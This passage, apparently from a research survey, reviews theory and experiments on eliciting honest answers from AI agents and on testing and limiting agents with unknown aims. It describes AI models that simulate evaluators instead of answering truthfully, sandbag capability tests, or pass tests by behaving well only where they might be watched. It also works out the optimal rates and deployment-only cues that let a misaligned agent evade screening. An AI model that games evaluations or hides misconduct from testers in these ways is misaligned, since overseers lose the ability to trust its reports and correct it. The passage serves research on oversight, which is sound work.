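A mistake is *learnable* if the agent's best guess about the evaluator's verdict differs from its best guess about the truth. Suppose an engineer finds a certain kind of bug only 30% of the time and never objects to correct code. If the agent is 90% sure that a program contains such a bug, there is a 27% chance that the engineer will call the program buggy, so the agent can expect more reward for calling it correct. Random mistakes don't have this effect. If the engineer instead gave the wrong verdict on a random 10% of programs, the chance of a "buggy" verdict would be 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%, and the agent could expect the most reward for answering honestly.

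**Theorem 5.2.** Suppose the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but makes some under other conditions. If the training strategy is indifferent between agents that are robustly capable in training, it may output an evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent.

This follows from Lemma 1. A reward for saying what is true and a reward for agreeing with the evaluator have the same optimal policies during training, but their optimal answers differ wherever the agent can predict that the evaluator is wrong.

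### How much the impossibility rules out

According to the paper's abstract, no feedback-based strategy that depends only on the agent's behaviour "with certainty produces an honest agent". The result also requires the training strategy to be indifferent between equally capable agents, a premise the abstract omits. The paper defines a strategy as indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it may output either. A real training run with fixed data and a fixed random seed outputs one particular agent, so it has an inductive bias even if the developers don't know what it is. On this definition, the last step of the argument is short, because developers who cannot rule out an evaluation simulator cannot be certain of avoiding one. The proof that the simulator would pass every test in training is more informative.

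The theorem also does not distinguish between likely and unlikely failures. A strategy that produces an evaluation simulator once in a million runs fails the standard of certainty, and so does one that produces it half the time. Engineers would choose the first if they could tell the two apart.

When honest reporting and simulating the evaluator score equally well in training, a known inductive bias could still favour one of them. To count on honest reporting, the designer would need evidence that this algorithm, applied to this kind of network, finds it first. Evidence from small models might not carry over to larger ones, because simulating an evaluator may be easier for a more capable model.

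Wider training conditions can also help, but only if the labels remain correct. An engineer who plants a subtle bug knows it is there, and can penalise an agent that predicts what a colleague would overlook. If the team instead adds difficult programs and has the same colleague mark them, training will include the colleague's learnable mistakes. By Theorem 5.1, a robustly capable agent is then certain to be an evaluation simulator, when before this was only possible.

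The result concerns behaviour, so it does not apply to feedback on the agent's internal representations. If developers could identify the part of a network that represents "this program has a bug", they could reward answers that match it. Giving the reporter access to the internals is not enough, because the reporter in the vault example already has that access and may still use it to predict what a person would believe. Developers would need evidence of how the reporter produces its answers. For example, they could change the internal representation of the diamond's location and check that the answer changes with it. Friedl and colleagues offer no solution, but they list interpretability methods among the work they hope will follow.

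The paper states several limits. It considers only questions about the values of variables, such as whether a program is correct, not questions about causes. It also assumes that the developers and the agent divide the world into the same variables and refer to them in a shared language, so the theorems don't cover an agent that has no concept of a diamond. Theorem 5.1 further assumes that the agent's answer affects nothing except its reward. This assumption suits a question-answering system better than it suits a car, whose braking changes what happens next. Lemma 1 does not make this assumption.

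### What earlier behaviour can exclude

Even an observer who knows exactly what an agent is trying to achieve may be unable to predict its next decision from its past behaviour. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, calculated how much that behaviour can rule out. They assume that the agent maximises expected utility according to its own causal model of the world, and that this model correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in the training environment. The observer sees the agent's decisions and their results in that environment, but not the model.

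One example is a medical system that chooses between treatments A and B. In training, 40% of patients have blood pressure at a certain level. All of these patients do well on A, and half do well on B. Hospitals then want to use the system for people who also take a second drug, which brings everyone's blood pressure to that level. The results for the original 40% are known, but the training data don't show how the other 60% would respond. The system's model may therefore predict a success rate anywhere between 40% and 100% for A, and between 20% and 80% for B.

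Since these ranges overlap, the observer can't rule out either treatment. Bellot and colleagues construct two causal models that match all the training data equally well. One predicts success rates of 80% for A and 20% for B, while the other predicts 40% for A and 80% for B. A system with either model would have behaved the same way until the second drug arrived.

By their Theorem 1, an observer can rule out a decision exactly when the worst case for some alternative is better than the best case for that decision. If 80% of the patients in training had had the relevant blood pressure, with the same success rates, A would succeed at least 80% of the time and B at most 60%, so the observer could be sure that the system would not choose B. With these success rates, the observer can rule out B only if the share of patients with that blood pressure is above two thirds.

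Records from several training environments can narrow the ranges, which gives designers another reason to train widely. Knowing what will change also matters. If the system learns only that something about blood pressure has changed, and nobody specifies what, the observer can't rule out any decision, however long the record is. Data on how common each blood-pressure level is in the new population can make its decisions partly predictable again.

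All of this assumes that the observer knows what the system values. If its internal goal could be anything, the observer cannot rule anything out from the record. If the goal is statistically tied to the measured outcome, the limits are wider but still informative. In the medical example, A's advantage in the system's model could be as low as −40 percentage points when the goal is known. If the observer knows only that the system counts a patient's good result on the official measure as a success at least 90% of the time, the lower limit is −64 points.

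Bellot and colleagues mostly hold the agent's goal fixed and treat its model of the world as unknown. Friedl and colleagues do the reverse, because they consider agents capable enough to have learned how the world works. Engineers who have just trained a self-driving car may be unsure of both its goal and its model of the world.

### Experiments with hidden answers

Researchers can't score answers that nobody can check, so they use questions with known answers, hide those answers from the training procedure, and see what the model does.

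*Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) describes an experiment very close to the code example. A model can call a program buggy and give an input meant to make it fail, which earns a reward r if the program does fail. Or it can call the program correct, which earns b without any check, because tests can't show that a program has no bugs. If a fraction p of the model's attempts to expose a bug succeed, honesty about buggy programs earns more reward on average when pr > b. One of the two code models succeeded 73.5% of the time before this training, so for that model r had to be more than about 1.36 times b for honesty to earn more.

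Comparing pr with b predicted much of what happened. Besides the code models, Bottman and Oblomkov tested models on logic puzzles and on arithmetic problems that the models could decline to answer. No run with pr above b ended with honesty at or below 20%, the level they count as a collapse. When pr was below b, the models in many runs learned to give the answer that nobody checked. Some avoided this because their attempts to back up the honest answer began to succeed more often before they stopped making them.

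The order of training can be part of the inductive bias, so models with the same final reward can differ in honesty. In one set of logic puzzles, models trained from the start with pr at 0.92 times b fell to between 4% and 15% honesty, and none was above 47% after 160 steps. When the same model was first trained with more generous rewards and then switched to that ratio, it stayed at least 67% honest in all three runs.

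High rewards for finding bugs also led the two code models to misjudge correct programs. With pr at three times b, they recognised only 45% and 52% of correct programs as correct, although calling a correct program buggy never earned anything. Training on buggy programs had made them more likely to answer "buggy" for any program. A designer who looked only at the reward for each program would not have predicted this.

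Before reinforcement learning began, Bottman and Oblomkov fitted a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a network's internal activations. In one of the logic settings, the probe could still identify the right answers after the models had stopped telling the truth, so the models still represented those answers internally. This supports the idea of using internal representations as feedback, though the probe had learned from examples with known answers.

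Another approach, from Harris and colleagues, tries to use evaluation simulators by describing the evaluator in each training prompt. If the model learns to give the answers that the described evaluator would reward, developers can describe a faultless evaluator at deployment and should get true answers. In a small test, a model judged whether users had solved one-digit sums correctly. Rejecting a wrong answer earned a reward of 1, accepting it earned between 0.5 and 1.5, and the prompt indicated how easily the evaluator would be swayed. After training, the researchers described an evaluator who could not be swayed, which had never occurred in training. Models trained with descriptions of the evaluator judged 73.8% of the sums correctly on average, compared with 51.5% for models trained without them.

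That average covers nine runs that differed only in their random seed. Six learned to follow the description, and three kept the starting model's habit of agreeing with the user, so developers using the same training strategy could get either kind of agent. The test was also easier than the code example, because with about half of the evaluators in training, accepting a wrong answer earned less reward than rejecting it. In a second experiment, all the training texts were politically slanted. Describing the slant raised the share of even-handed answers from 49.8% to 64.8%, but the model had scored 82.0% before it saw any of these texts.

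*Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues) reports that research is divided on whether easy or hard training data help more, and on which questions. Learning from easy questions might fail if the data contain a feature that stands out more than truth, a possibility examined in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026). Canavan and colleagues trained probes on simple statements that one thing is larger than another, then used the probes to judge solutions to mathematical word problems. They also tried methods that use no labels.

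Adding a character who agreed with one of two solutions, chosen at random, lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation usually changed it by less than 5 points. Another task was to identify which statements in a political collection were factually correct, but the labels from almost every method followed the speaker's political leaning more closely than the facts. A character's approval is the kind of cue an evaluation simulator would follow, although the experiments don't show that the models were simulating anyone.

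Some results were better. A probe trained only on easy statements ranked a malicious sequence of computer commands above a safe one 87% of the time in a model with 70 billion parameters, but only 67% of the time in one with 8 billion. Canavan and colleagues did not test methods that retrain the whole model, and acknowledge that some of their data were artificial. They warn that if developers use such methods to catch AI systems breaking the law in ways people would not notice, nobody will have the labels needed to reveal a failure, which may stay hidden until it does serious damage.

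## Testing an agent whose aims and abilities are unknown

To calculate that a braking bonus between 0.855 and 0.993 gives the right policy, the designer must know what the car gains from driving on and how good its sensor is. With a trained network, the designer knows neither. The designer could test the car before deployment and use the results to set its rewards and permissions, but a car with other aims may then do better by imitating a different car during the test.

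### Types, and tests as reports

An agent's *type* is everything relevant that it knows about itself before any signal arrives. Bergemann and colleagues define it as the agent's capability (its possible actions and the quality of its information), its prior over the states, and its payoff from each action in each state, which includes its bias. The signal comes later and is also hidden from the designer, who therefore knows neither which car came out of training nor what that car's sensor picks up at the crossing.

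Any behaviour before deployment that affects how the agent is later treated works as a *report* of its type. Bergemann and colleagues count test scores, interviews with the system, trial periods and actions submitted for approval as reports. If a company gives payment-system access only to models that score below a certain level on a hacking test, a low score is in effect a claim to be a harmless type.

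An agent can hide an ability during a test, but it cannot fake one it lacks. A car that recognises pedestrians at 80 metres can drive as if it saw only 40 metres ahead, but a car that sees only 40 metres cannot pass the test at 80. A high score therefore sets a lower limit on capability, but a low score does not set an upper limit. Bergemann and colleagues write t ⊵ t′ when type t can pass every test that type t′ can. Every type can pass as itself, and if t can pass as t′ and t′ as t″, then t can pass as t″. But an agent can misrepresent its aims, because two equally capable cars can each pass as the other, however much their biases differ.

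### Honesty before the signal, obedience after it

The designer first commits to a scheme. The agent then moves through it in this order:

1. The agent learns its type.
2. It reports a type, which may be its own or any other that it can pass as.
3. The scheme recommends a plan, with an action for every possible signal, and fixes the rewards that go with that report.
4. The agent receives its private signal from the sensors it really has.
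5. It takes any action it is able to take, and gets its own payoff plus the reward.

Actual schemes could be far more complicated, with many tests and arbitrary rules for combining the scores. Proposition 1, the *revelation principle*, is that the designer loses nothing by considering only schemes in which the agent does best by reporting its true type and then following the plan. The proof converts any scheme into an honest one, which recommends whatever the reported type would have done in the old scheme and gives the same rewards. Lying in the new scheme gets the agent only what it could have got by imitating another type in the old one, and that was no better than what it chose to do. The result helps calculate what the best scheme can achieve, but it gives no reason to expect honest answers on the tests a company actually runs.

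Because the agent acts after it reports, the scheme has to deter it from lying and then disobeying. Suppose the two cars from the discussion of braking bonuses are equally capable. The cautious one values driving on at 1 − 5p and follows the right policy when given a bonus of 0.95 for braking. The hasty one values driving on at 1 + 5p, so the designer's best option is to make it brake every time. If the designer cannot tell which car training has produced, the scheme can offer a choice. A car that reports "cautious" gets 0.95 whenever it brakes. A car that reports "hasty" must always brake, gets the same 0.95 each time, and receives an extra reward k for its report.

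If the hasty car reported "cautious" and then followed the cautious car's plan, it would gain 0.044 per approach compared with always braking. But nothing makes it follow the plan, and with the cautious car's rewards it does best to drive on after every reading, which gains 0.150. Setting k at 0.05 would therefore deter the hasty car from lying only if it had to follow the plan afterwards.

Proposition 2 gives the general test, for rewards that do not depend on the state. Let G(t, t′) be what type t expects to get from the rewards meant for t′ when it picks its own best action after each signal. A policy that every type is able to carry out is implementable exactly when two conditions hold. For each type, the rewards must support the right response to the signals, which is the cycle condition of Lemma 1. It must also be possible to choose those rewards so that every cycle of types t₁, t₂,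 …, tₙ, in which each can pass as the next and tₙ can pass as t₁, satisfies

[G(t₁, t₁) − G(t₁, t₂)] + [G(t₂, t₂) − G(t₂, t₃)] + … + [G(tₙ, tₙ) − G(tₙ, t₁)] ≥ 0.

Rewards that depend only on the report, such as k, cancel out around the cycle. The cautious car prefers its own rewards by 0.034 and the hasty car prefers the other car's by 0.150, so the sum is −0.116 and the policy fails. For the hasty car to report honestly, k would have to be at least 0.150, but if k were above 0.034, the cautious car would claim to be hasty too. Changing the braking bonus does not help, because the hasty car values driving on more after every reading. If the designer offers both cars the bonus of 0.95, the hasty one never brakes. Making every car brake is then better once the chance of a hasty car exceeds about 41%.

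A difference in capability can break the cycle. Suppose the hasty car can also reverse into a tight parking space and the cautious car cannot. The designer can then give an extra reward of k = 0.2 for passing a parking test and afterwards make the car brake every time. The hasty car collects this extra reward, which the cautious car can't earn. If only the cautious car can park, the designer reserves its rewards for cars that pass and needs no extra reward. Although parking has nothing to do with pedestrians, the test separates the cars, but only because the designer already knows which bias goes with which skill.

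### When permissions depend on capability tests

AI companies mostly respond to test results by granting or withholding permissions rather than by making payments. Bergemann and colleagues quote policies from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI that tie deployment to measured capability. They also build a purely theoretical model of *sandbagging*, which means scoring low on purpose.

This example uses the same squared losses as the earlier one, in which a car aims to exceed the safe speed by its bias b. Now the safe speed is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 km/h, the car measures it exactly, and the car cannot go faster than its top speed c. The designer can impose a speed limit that depends on the top speed the car reached in a test.

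For a car of known type, the best limit is the lower of c and 100 − b. For example, a limit of 60 on a car with a bias of 40 takes effect whenever the safe speed is above 20. The car then drives too fast when the safe speed is between 20 and 60 and too slowly when it is between 60 and 100. At the best limit, these errors balance. In the next example, which also uses invented numbers, the car is equally likely to be either of two types.

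| | Slower car (top speed 80) | Faster car (top speed 100) | Loss with one limit for both | Loss with limits set by the test | Loss if the designer knew the type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster car less biased | Bias 40, best limit 60 | Bias 10, best limit 90 | 468 | 417 | 417 |
| Faster car more biased | Bias 10, best limit 80 | Bias 40, best limit 60 | 468 | 468 | 423 |

In the upper row, the test works as well as knowing the car's type. The faster car shows its full speed because this gets it the higher limit, and the slower car would like that limit but can't pass the test. In the lower row, the faster car would receive a limit of 60 if it showed its speed in the test, but 80 if it drove slowly. The designer's best option is to ignore the test and set a single limit of about 71. Believing the test would be worse than not running it, because both cars would get a limit of 80 and the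 loss would be 490.

Bergemann and colleagues prove this for a continuous range of capabilities. If more capable agents are never more biased, testing gives the designer the same payoff as knowing the agent's type. If more capable agents are never less biased, the best single limit for all agents does as well as any limits based on tests. In general, testing matches the payoff from knowing the type exactly when the best limit for a known type never falls as capability rises. If agents of middling capability are the most biased, the designer sets one limit for a group of them and relaxes it for agents that prove they are more capable than that group.

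The test in the lower row is useless because the designer can only choose what the cars are permitted to do. A payment for reaching 100 km/h could separate the two cars, as the parking test did, if it were worth more to the faster car than the looser limit. Bergemann and colleagues also consider only upper limits in this example, and note that other sets of permitted actions can do slightly better. The larger problem is that the designer must already know how bias varies with capability for the test to be useful. Whether more capable systems are better or worse aligned is one of the main things a developer would want to learn from a test.

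The warning about incentives requires fewer assumptions. Whenever a higher score leads to tighter limits, an agent that wants more freedom has a reason to score low. Policies that require stricter safeguards for more capable models can create this incentive, but only if the safeguards deprive the model of something it values.

### Tests that look like the real task

None of this distinguishes between two equally capable agents with different aims. *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, 2024) proposed hiding from the agent whether its current task is a test. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) defines an agent as having *imperfect recall* if it can forget information it once had. Developers can impose this on a software agent by restarting it from the same saved state for every task, so it never knows how many tasks came before.

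In their model, the agent is either aligned or misaligned, and it takes a good or a bad action each time it acts. Its actions in tests don't affect the world, and the payoffs come from deployment.

| | Designer | Aligned agent | Misaligned agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deployment | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Good action in deployment | G | G | −1 |
| Bad action in deployment | −1 | −1 | R |

If the agent could recognise tests, both types would take the good action in all of them and the results would be worthless. If it can't, it has to behave the same way in tests and in deployment, though it may randomise. Suppose there are N tests, and the designer deploys the agent only if it takes the good action in every one. A misaligned agent that takes the good action with probability p passes with probability pᴺ and then expects to earn R − (R + 1)p. The product is largest at

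p = N/(N + 1) × R/(R + 1).

With R = 9 and an even chance at the start that the agent is misaligned, this gives:

| Number of tests | Probability that a misaligned agent takes the good action | Probability that it passes every test | Chance that an agent that passed is misaligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 45% | 31% |
| 10 | 82% | 13% | 12% |
| 50 | 88% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

More tests reveal more misaligned agents, which Chen and colleagues call the *screening effect*. Misaligned agents that pass the tests also behave better on the real task, because they can't rule out that it is another test (the *disciplining effect*). This second effect has a ceiling of R/(R + 1), here 90%, because above that a misaligned agent would rather not be deployed.

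When R × G is greater than 1, the designer can do better than exclude every misaligned agent. With R = 9 and G = 1, an agent that takes the good action 90% of the time is worth 0.8 per task to the designer, even if everyone knows it is misaligned. The designer can commit to deploying any agent that takes the good action in slightly less than 90% of a large number of tests. A misaligned agent will then stay just above the cut-off and almost certainly be deployed. This works for tasks where mistakes do little harm. If a bad action does 99 times as much harm as a good action does good, R × G is only 1/11, and the designer should try to exclude misaligned agents.

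Commitment matters because the designer will be tempted to break the rule after seeing the test results. If even a misaligned agent is worth deploying, the designer will deploy it regardless of the results, and an agent that expects this has no reason to behave. Chen and colleagues show that without commitment the designer can still screen agents, but gains nothing from disciplined agents.

A designer can also keep an agent with a memory uncertain by picking the number of tests at random. If many tests are possible, this works about as well as testing an agent without a memory, provided the designer can commit to the testing plan. Without that commitment, the tests become useless. An agent that counts its tasks knows that the last one on the designer's list must be real, and a misaligned agent takes the bad action there. Until then it has passed every test, as an aligned agent would have,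 so the designer has learned nothing from the tests.

### When something gives the real task away

Chen and colleagues relax the strong assumption that tests are perfectly disguised, and let the agent receive clues about whether its task is real. If every possible clue appears in tests with at least some minimum probability, enough tests will still expose a misaligned agent almost surely. The agent has to take the bad action after at least one kind of clue, because otherwise deployment wouldn't be worthwhile to it, and that clue will appear in some test.

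The result fails if some clue appears only in deployment. If the clue appears in a fraction q of real tasks, a misaligned agent can take the good action whenever it is absent. The agent's expected payoff from deployment is then qR − (1 − q), which is positive when q exceeds 1/(R + 1), or 10% for R = 9. Above that point, adding tests can make a misaligned agent more likely to pass. If q is 20% and the tests contain no clues, Chen and colleagues' formula implies that the agent passes a single test 56% of the time, five tests 72% of the time, and eight or more tests every time. Once deployed, it takes the bad action on one task in five.

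Current models have some ability to tell tests from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) cites an earlier benchmark of 1,000 transcripts on which frontier models reached an AUROC of up to 0.83, and 0.95 when the transcripts came from agents at work. AUROC is the probability that a model rates a random test as more test-like than a random real task, so 0.5 is guessing. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), linear probes of internal activations separated test prompts from deployment prompts with an AUROC above 0.7 in all six models tested. The same study mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model so often remarked that it was being tested.

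These averages don't show which case of the theory applies. An AUROC of 0.83 could come from many weak hints that also occur in tests, in which case screening still works, or from a few features of real tasks that no test reproduces, in which case it doesn't. *EvalDetectBench* also measures only whether models can tell tests from real tasks, not whether they would act on the difference. A developer can at least remove clues unique to real tasks, by replaying recorded real tasks as tests or by restricting real inputs to the kinds that tests cover. Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, point out that better AI will help people write realistic tests but will also be better at spotting them, and nobody knows which ability will grow faster.

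### Payoffs, foresight and promises

Small changes in the agent's assumed payoffs can reverse these results. Kovařík and colleagues imagine a coding assistant that faces 1,000 tests and then 10,000 real tasks. A misaligned version prefers to write insecure code, which has a payoff of 1 each time, while not being deployed has a payoff of 0. It can't tell tests from real tasks, and a single insecure answer in a test disqualifies it. Its behaviour depends on its payoff for writing secure code on a real task.

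| Value of writing secure code | Share of insecure answers | Chance of passing all tests | Insecure answers in 10,000 tasks, if it passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 50% | Almost zero | About 5,000 |
| 0 | 0.1% | 37% | About 10 |
| 0.001 or more | None | 100% | None |

Kovařík and colleagues work out the middle row, and their formula also gives the other two. A change of one thousandth in an agent's preferences turns it from one that fails most of the time into one that never misbehaves, and no existing method measures a model's preferences that precisely. The middle row also shows how much a clean record can mislead. If a misaligned assistant wrote insecure code on a fixed 1% of tasks, passing 1,000 tests would reduce a 50% chance of misalignment to less than 1 in 20,000. If it instead chose strategically how often to write insecure code, the chance would still be about 27% after a clean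 record.

The calculation requires the agent to know the number of tests and the rule for deployment, work out the best rate, and then randomise at that rate. Chen and colleagues also assume that the way the agent reasons about its place in the sequence never makes it regret its plan. How to reason about this is the disputed point in the Sleeping Beauty puzzle. The UK AI Security Institute's *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, a research agenda, lists how to model agents with limited reasoning as an open problem. An agent that doesn't plan ahead like this is easier to catch because it doesn't adjust to the tests, but if it passes them, they don't restrain its behaviour in deployment.

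Bergemann and colleagues reply that foresight may be unnecessary. If developers retrain or discard systems whose misconduct they detect, the remaining systems will be those that misbehave only where they are not observed, whether or not they understand why. This seems right for misconduct that testing has selected against many times, but it is less convincing for the exact rates in the tables, which would need a very large number of rounds of selection to emerge.

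An agent may also doubt the designer's promises. In the lower row of the speed example, the common limit of 71 works only if the designer ignores the test. A designer who looked at the result would want to lower the faster car's limit to 60, and a car that expected this would hide its speed. Companies often revise their deployment rules, so a model has little reason to believe that today's rule will still apply after it has been tested. A designer can more credibly promise rewards that it loses nothing by giving, but promised outcomes did not improve models' work in Zhou and Ackerman's experiment, which suggests that a promise in a prompt may have no effect. Bergemann and colleagues study a single round, and Tian (2026) extends their framework to repeated interaction in *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments*. In a stylised example, Tian finds that an agent underperforms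 more when its scores carry more weight in later deployment decisions.

Every scheme in this section also needs someone who can recognise a bad action in a test. Kovařík and colleagues add a third option to their model, a harmful action that the evaluator cannot tell from a good one. With that option, a misaligned agent never needs to comply, and no number of tests reveals it. The models also assume that the designer knows every action an agent could take, though not which ones this agent can carry out. The UK AI Security Institute asks what happens without that assumption. Economists have found good contracts for agents with unknown options, but their proofs assume that none of those options could severely harm the principal.

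## How much information and freedom to give an agent that may be biased

A designer who can't correct an agent's aims can still limit what it may do and what it may know. An 80 km/h limit reduces the harm from a self-driving car that is biased toward speeding, but it also holds the car to 80 when its sensors show that 95 would be safe. *Random Cap* (Jia, 2026) calls this the trade-off between commitment and flexibility, and traces its study to the economist Bengt Holmström in the 1970s. The same trade-off arises when a legislature caps spending or a trade agreement caps tariffs, because the people who know how much is needed tend to want more.

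### The best cap for a known bias

We return to the speed-limit example, with its squared losses and fixed bias b, but ignore the car's top speed and let the state θ be equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The designer knows b, never sees θ, and can only set a cap c. The agent takes the action θ + b or c, whichever is lower. For a cap of at least b, there are two cases.

- If θ is below c − b, the cap doesn't bind and the loss is b². This happens with probability c − b.
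- If θ is above c − b, the agent takes the action c and the loss is (c − θ)². Integrating from c − b to 1 gives [b³ + (1 − c)³]/3.

Adding the two parts gives the expected loss

L(c) = cb² − (2/3)b³ + (1 − c)³/3.

The derivative of the expected loss with respect to the cap c is b² − (1 − c)², which is negative below c = 1 − b and positive above it, so the best cap is 1 − b. The expected loss at this cap is b² − (4/3)b³. This formula holds for b below one half. If the bias is larger, the designer does best to give the agent no freedom and fix the action at 0.5.

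| Bias | Best cap | Loss with the best cap | Loss with full freedom | Loss with a fixed action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.009 | 0.010 | 0.083 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.029 | 0.040 | 0.083 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.054 | 0.090 | 0.083 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.075 | 0.160 | 0.083 |

With a bias of 0.2, most of the benefit comes from letting the agent choose its action, and the rest comes from the cap. With a bias of 0.3, full freedom is worse than a fixed action, but freedom under a cap is clearly better than both.

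The cap of 0.8 wastes information whenever the state is above 0.8. In those states both designer and agent would prefer a higher action, as *Optimal Delegation in a Multidimensional World* (2022) points out for caps of this kind. The designer can't lift the cap for those states alone, because the agent would also choose actions above 0.8 when the state is between 0.6 and 0.8.

Forbidding a middle range of actions sometimes works better than a cap. In an example from Jia, rescaled to a car, the safe speed is equally likely to be 40 or 90 km/h, and the car prefers to drive 10 km/h faster. If the designer permits only 40 and 90, the car picks the right speed each time, because even on the slower road its preferred speed of 50 is closer to 40 than to 90. Under a cap of 90, it would drive at 50 on that road. Jia shows that forbidding a middle range also beats a cap when the state (here, the safe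 speed) can take any value but usually falls near one of two points.

When a bias affects two of an agent's decisions, the designer can sometimes make its effects offset each other. Suppose an agent wants to overspend by the same amount on each of two projects. If the designer fixes the total and lets the agent choose the split, the two biases cancel and the agent divides the money as the designer would. *Optimal Delegation in a Multidimensional World* finds that fixing the total is optimal in some cases, although the total then no longer depends on what the agent knows.

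### When the designer does not know the bias

After training, the designer rarely knows b exactly. In their Example II, Bergemann and colleagues let the bias vary around an average b̄ with variance σ². They call b̄ *mean alignment* and use σ² to measure *interpretability*, so a lower variance means the designer knows the bias more precisely. Every possible agent can take any action and observes the state exactly.

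The best cap follows from averaging L(c) over the possible biases. In the derivative, b² becomes its average, b̄² + σ², so the best cap is

1 − √(b̄² + σ²),

provided that this is at least as high as the largest possible bias. Bergemann and colleagues also prove that the designer gains nothing by asking the agent about its bias and offering different permissions for different answers. More biased agents want looser caps, while the designer wants to give them tighter ones.

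Alignment and interpretability are *substitutes in the instrument* because the cap depends only on b̄² + σ². An agent with a bias of exactly 0.25 should get a cap of 0.75. An agent whose bias is equally likely to be 0.05 or 0.35 should get the same cap, because its average bias is 0.2, its standard deviation is 0.15, and 0.2² + 0.15² = 0.25². The designer can therefore justify a looser cap by lowering the average bias or by making the bias more predictable.

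They are *complements in value* because improving one makes improving the other more valuable. The table gives the expected loss under the best cap when the bias equals its average, and when it is equally likely to be 0.15 above or below that average. The last column gives the expected loss if the designer learns whether the bias is above or below average before setting the cap.

| Average bias | Bias equals the average | Bias 0.15 above or below, designer doesn't know which | Bias 0.15 above or below, designer finds out which |
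|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.0293 | 0.0378 | 0.0338 |
| 0.3 | 0.0540 | 0.0558 | 0.0495 |
| 0.4 | 0.0747 | 0.0699 | 0.0625 |

Making the bias predictable reduces the loss by about 0.008 when the average bias is 0.2, but by only 0.002 when it is 0.3. A better-aligned agent gets more freedom, so its choices matter more. At an average of 0.4, predictability raises the loss by about 0.005. The cap is then tight enough to restrain the more biased agent, and the designer benefits from the chance that an unpredictable bias turns out to be the smaller one. Under full freedom, predictability would reduce the loss by 0.0225 in every row.

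The word "interpretability" is misleading here. Bergemann and colleagues give evaluations and probes of a model's internals as examples, but a designer uses these to learn about an existing agent, and they don't move its bias to the average. The last column describes this case better, and its pattern is reversed. Learning the bias saves about 0.004 when the average is 0.2, 0.006 at 0.3 and 0.007 at 0.4. The complementarity therefore applies to training methods that produce more predictable agents, while tools for inspecting an agent are worth more in this example when the agent is likely to be badly biased.

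The cap also affects which training method to choose. Bergemann and colleagues imagine a range of methods in which a lower average bias comes with more uncertainty about the bias. A designer who had to give the agent full freedom would choose a method with an average bias of about 0.31 and a standard deviation of about 0.11. With the best cap available, the designer would choose an average of 0.28 and a standard deviation of 0.20, because the cap limits the damage from the most biased agents.

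### A better sensor can make a biased agent worse

So far the agent has observed the state exactly. The designer can also restrict what the agent observes, which is sometimes better than restricting its actions. In *Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions*, Xu (2024) studies an agent that chooses between two actions after seeing a signal with two possible values. Delegation is strictly better than deciding without the signal if and only if the agent would take a different action for each value and the designer, seeing the same signal, would make the same choices.

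Suppose a pedestrian is in the road on 25% of approaches to a school. The designer wants the car to brake when the probability of a pedestrian exceeds 1%, but the car brakes only when it exceeds 20%. The two readings are equally likely.

| Sensor | Posterior after each reading | What the car does | Designer's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 22% or 28% | Always brakes | 0.75 |
| Better | 10% or 40% | Drives on at 10% | 5.25 |
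| Excellent | 0.5% or 49.5% | Drives on at 0.5% | 0.50 |

With the better sensor, the car has a reason to drive on when the designer would still want it to brake. Only the excellent sensor is accurate enough that this disagreement no longer matters. Xu proves more generally that giving a biased agent a more informative signal can leave the designer worse off. But the designer has to know the agent's bias to choose the right sensor.

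### Friend or foe

In *Friend or Foe*, Fudenberg and Liang (2025) ask what information to reveal to an AI whose objective may be to help or to harm. Their example is cardiac ablation, a treatment for irregular heartbeat. A hospital knows what share of patients in each age group need the treatment. It could let an AI use other attributes, such as the timing of the irregular beats, diet or recent travel, but it doesn't know how these relate to the need for treatment.

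1. The hospital knows the share p of patients who need treatment. It chooses an attribute that divides the group into parts of known size.
2. The AI knows how the attribute relates to need. It reports what share of each part needs treatment.
3. The hospital checks that the reported shares average to p, and then treats every part in which the reported share is at least half.

Treating a patient who needs it is worth 1, treating one who doesn't is worth −1, and not treating is worth 0. An aligned AI reports the truth, while a misaligned one chooses the most harmful report that passes the check. In the best case, the AI is aligned and the attribute is as useful as it could be. In the worst case, the AI is misaligned and the attribute relates to need in the most harmful way. The hospital gives the worst case a weight of α and the best case a weight of 1 − α.

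Suppose 25% of patients need treatment and the attribute singles out 1% of all patients. The AI can't persuade the hospital to treat the other 99%, because at least half of them would have to need treatment, which contradicts the known 25%. It can affect only the 1%, so the best case is 0.01 and the worst is −0.01. If the attribute singles out a larger share q, up to 25%, the best case is q and the worst is −q. Since both change at the same rate, the hospital should choose q = 25% if α is below one half and reveal nothing if it is above. The same cut-off applies to every group in which fewer than a third or more than two thirds of patients need treatment.

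In more balanced groups the AI has more room to lie. Suppose 40% of patients need treatment and the attribute identifies exactly those patients. A misaligned AI can report that none of them need treatment and that two thirds of the other 60% do. These figures average to 40%, so they pass the check, and the hospital treats the 60% who don't need it. If the attribute instead identifies slightly less than 20% of patients, this lie no longer works, because 40% of the whole group is less than half of the remaining patients, so the hospital wouldn't treat them.

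| Attribute | Best case | Worst case | Best choice when α is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singles out 40% | 0.4 | −0.6 | Below 1/3 |
| Singles out just under 20% | 0.2 | −0.2 | Between 1/3 and 1/2 |
| None | 0 | 0 | Above 1/2 |

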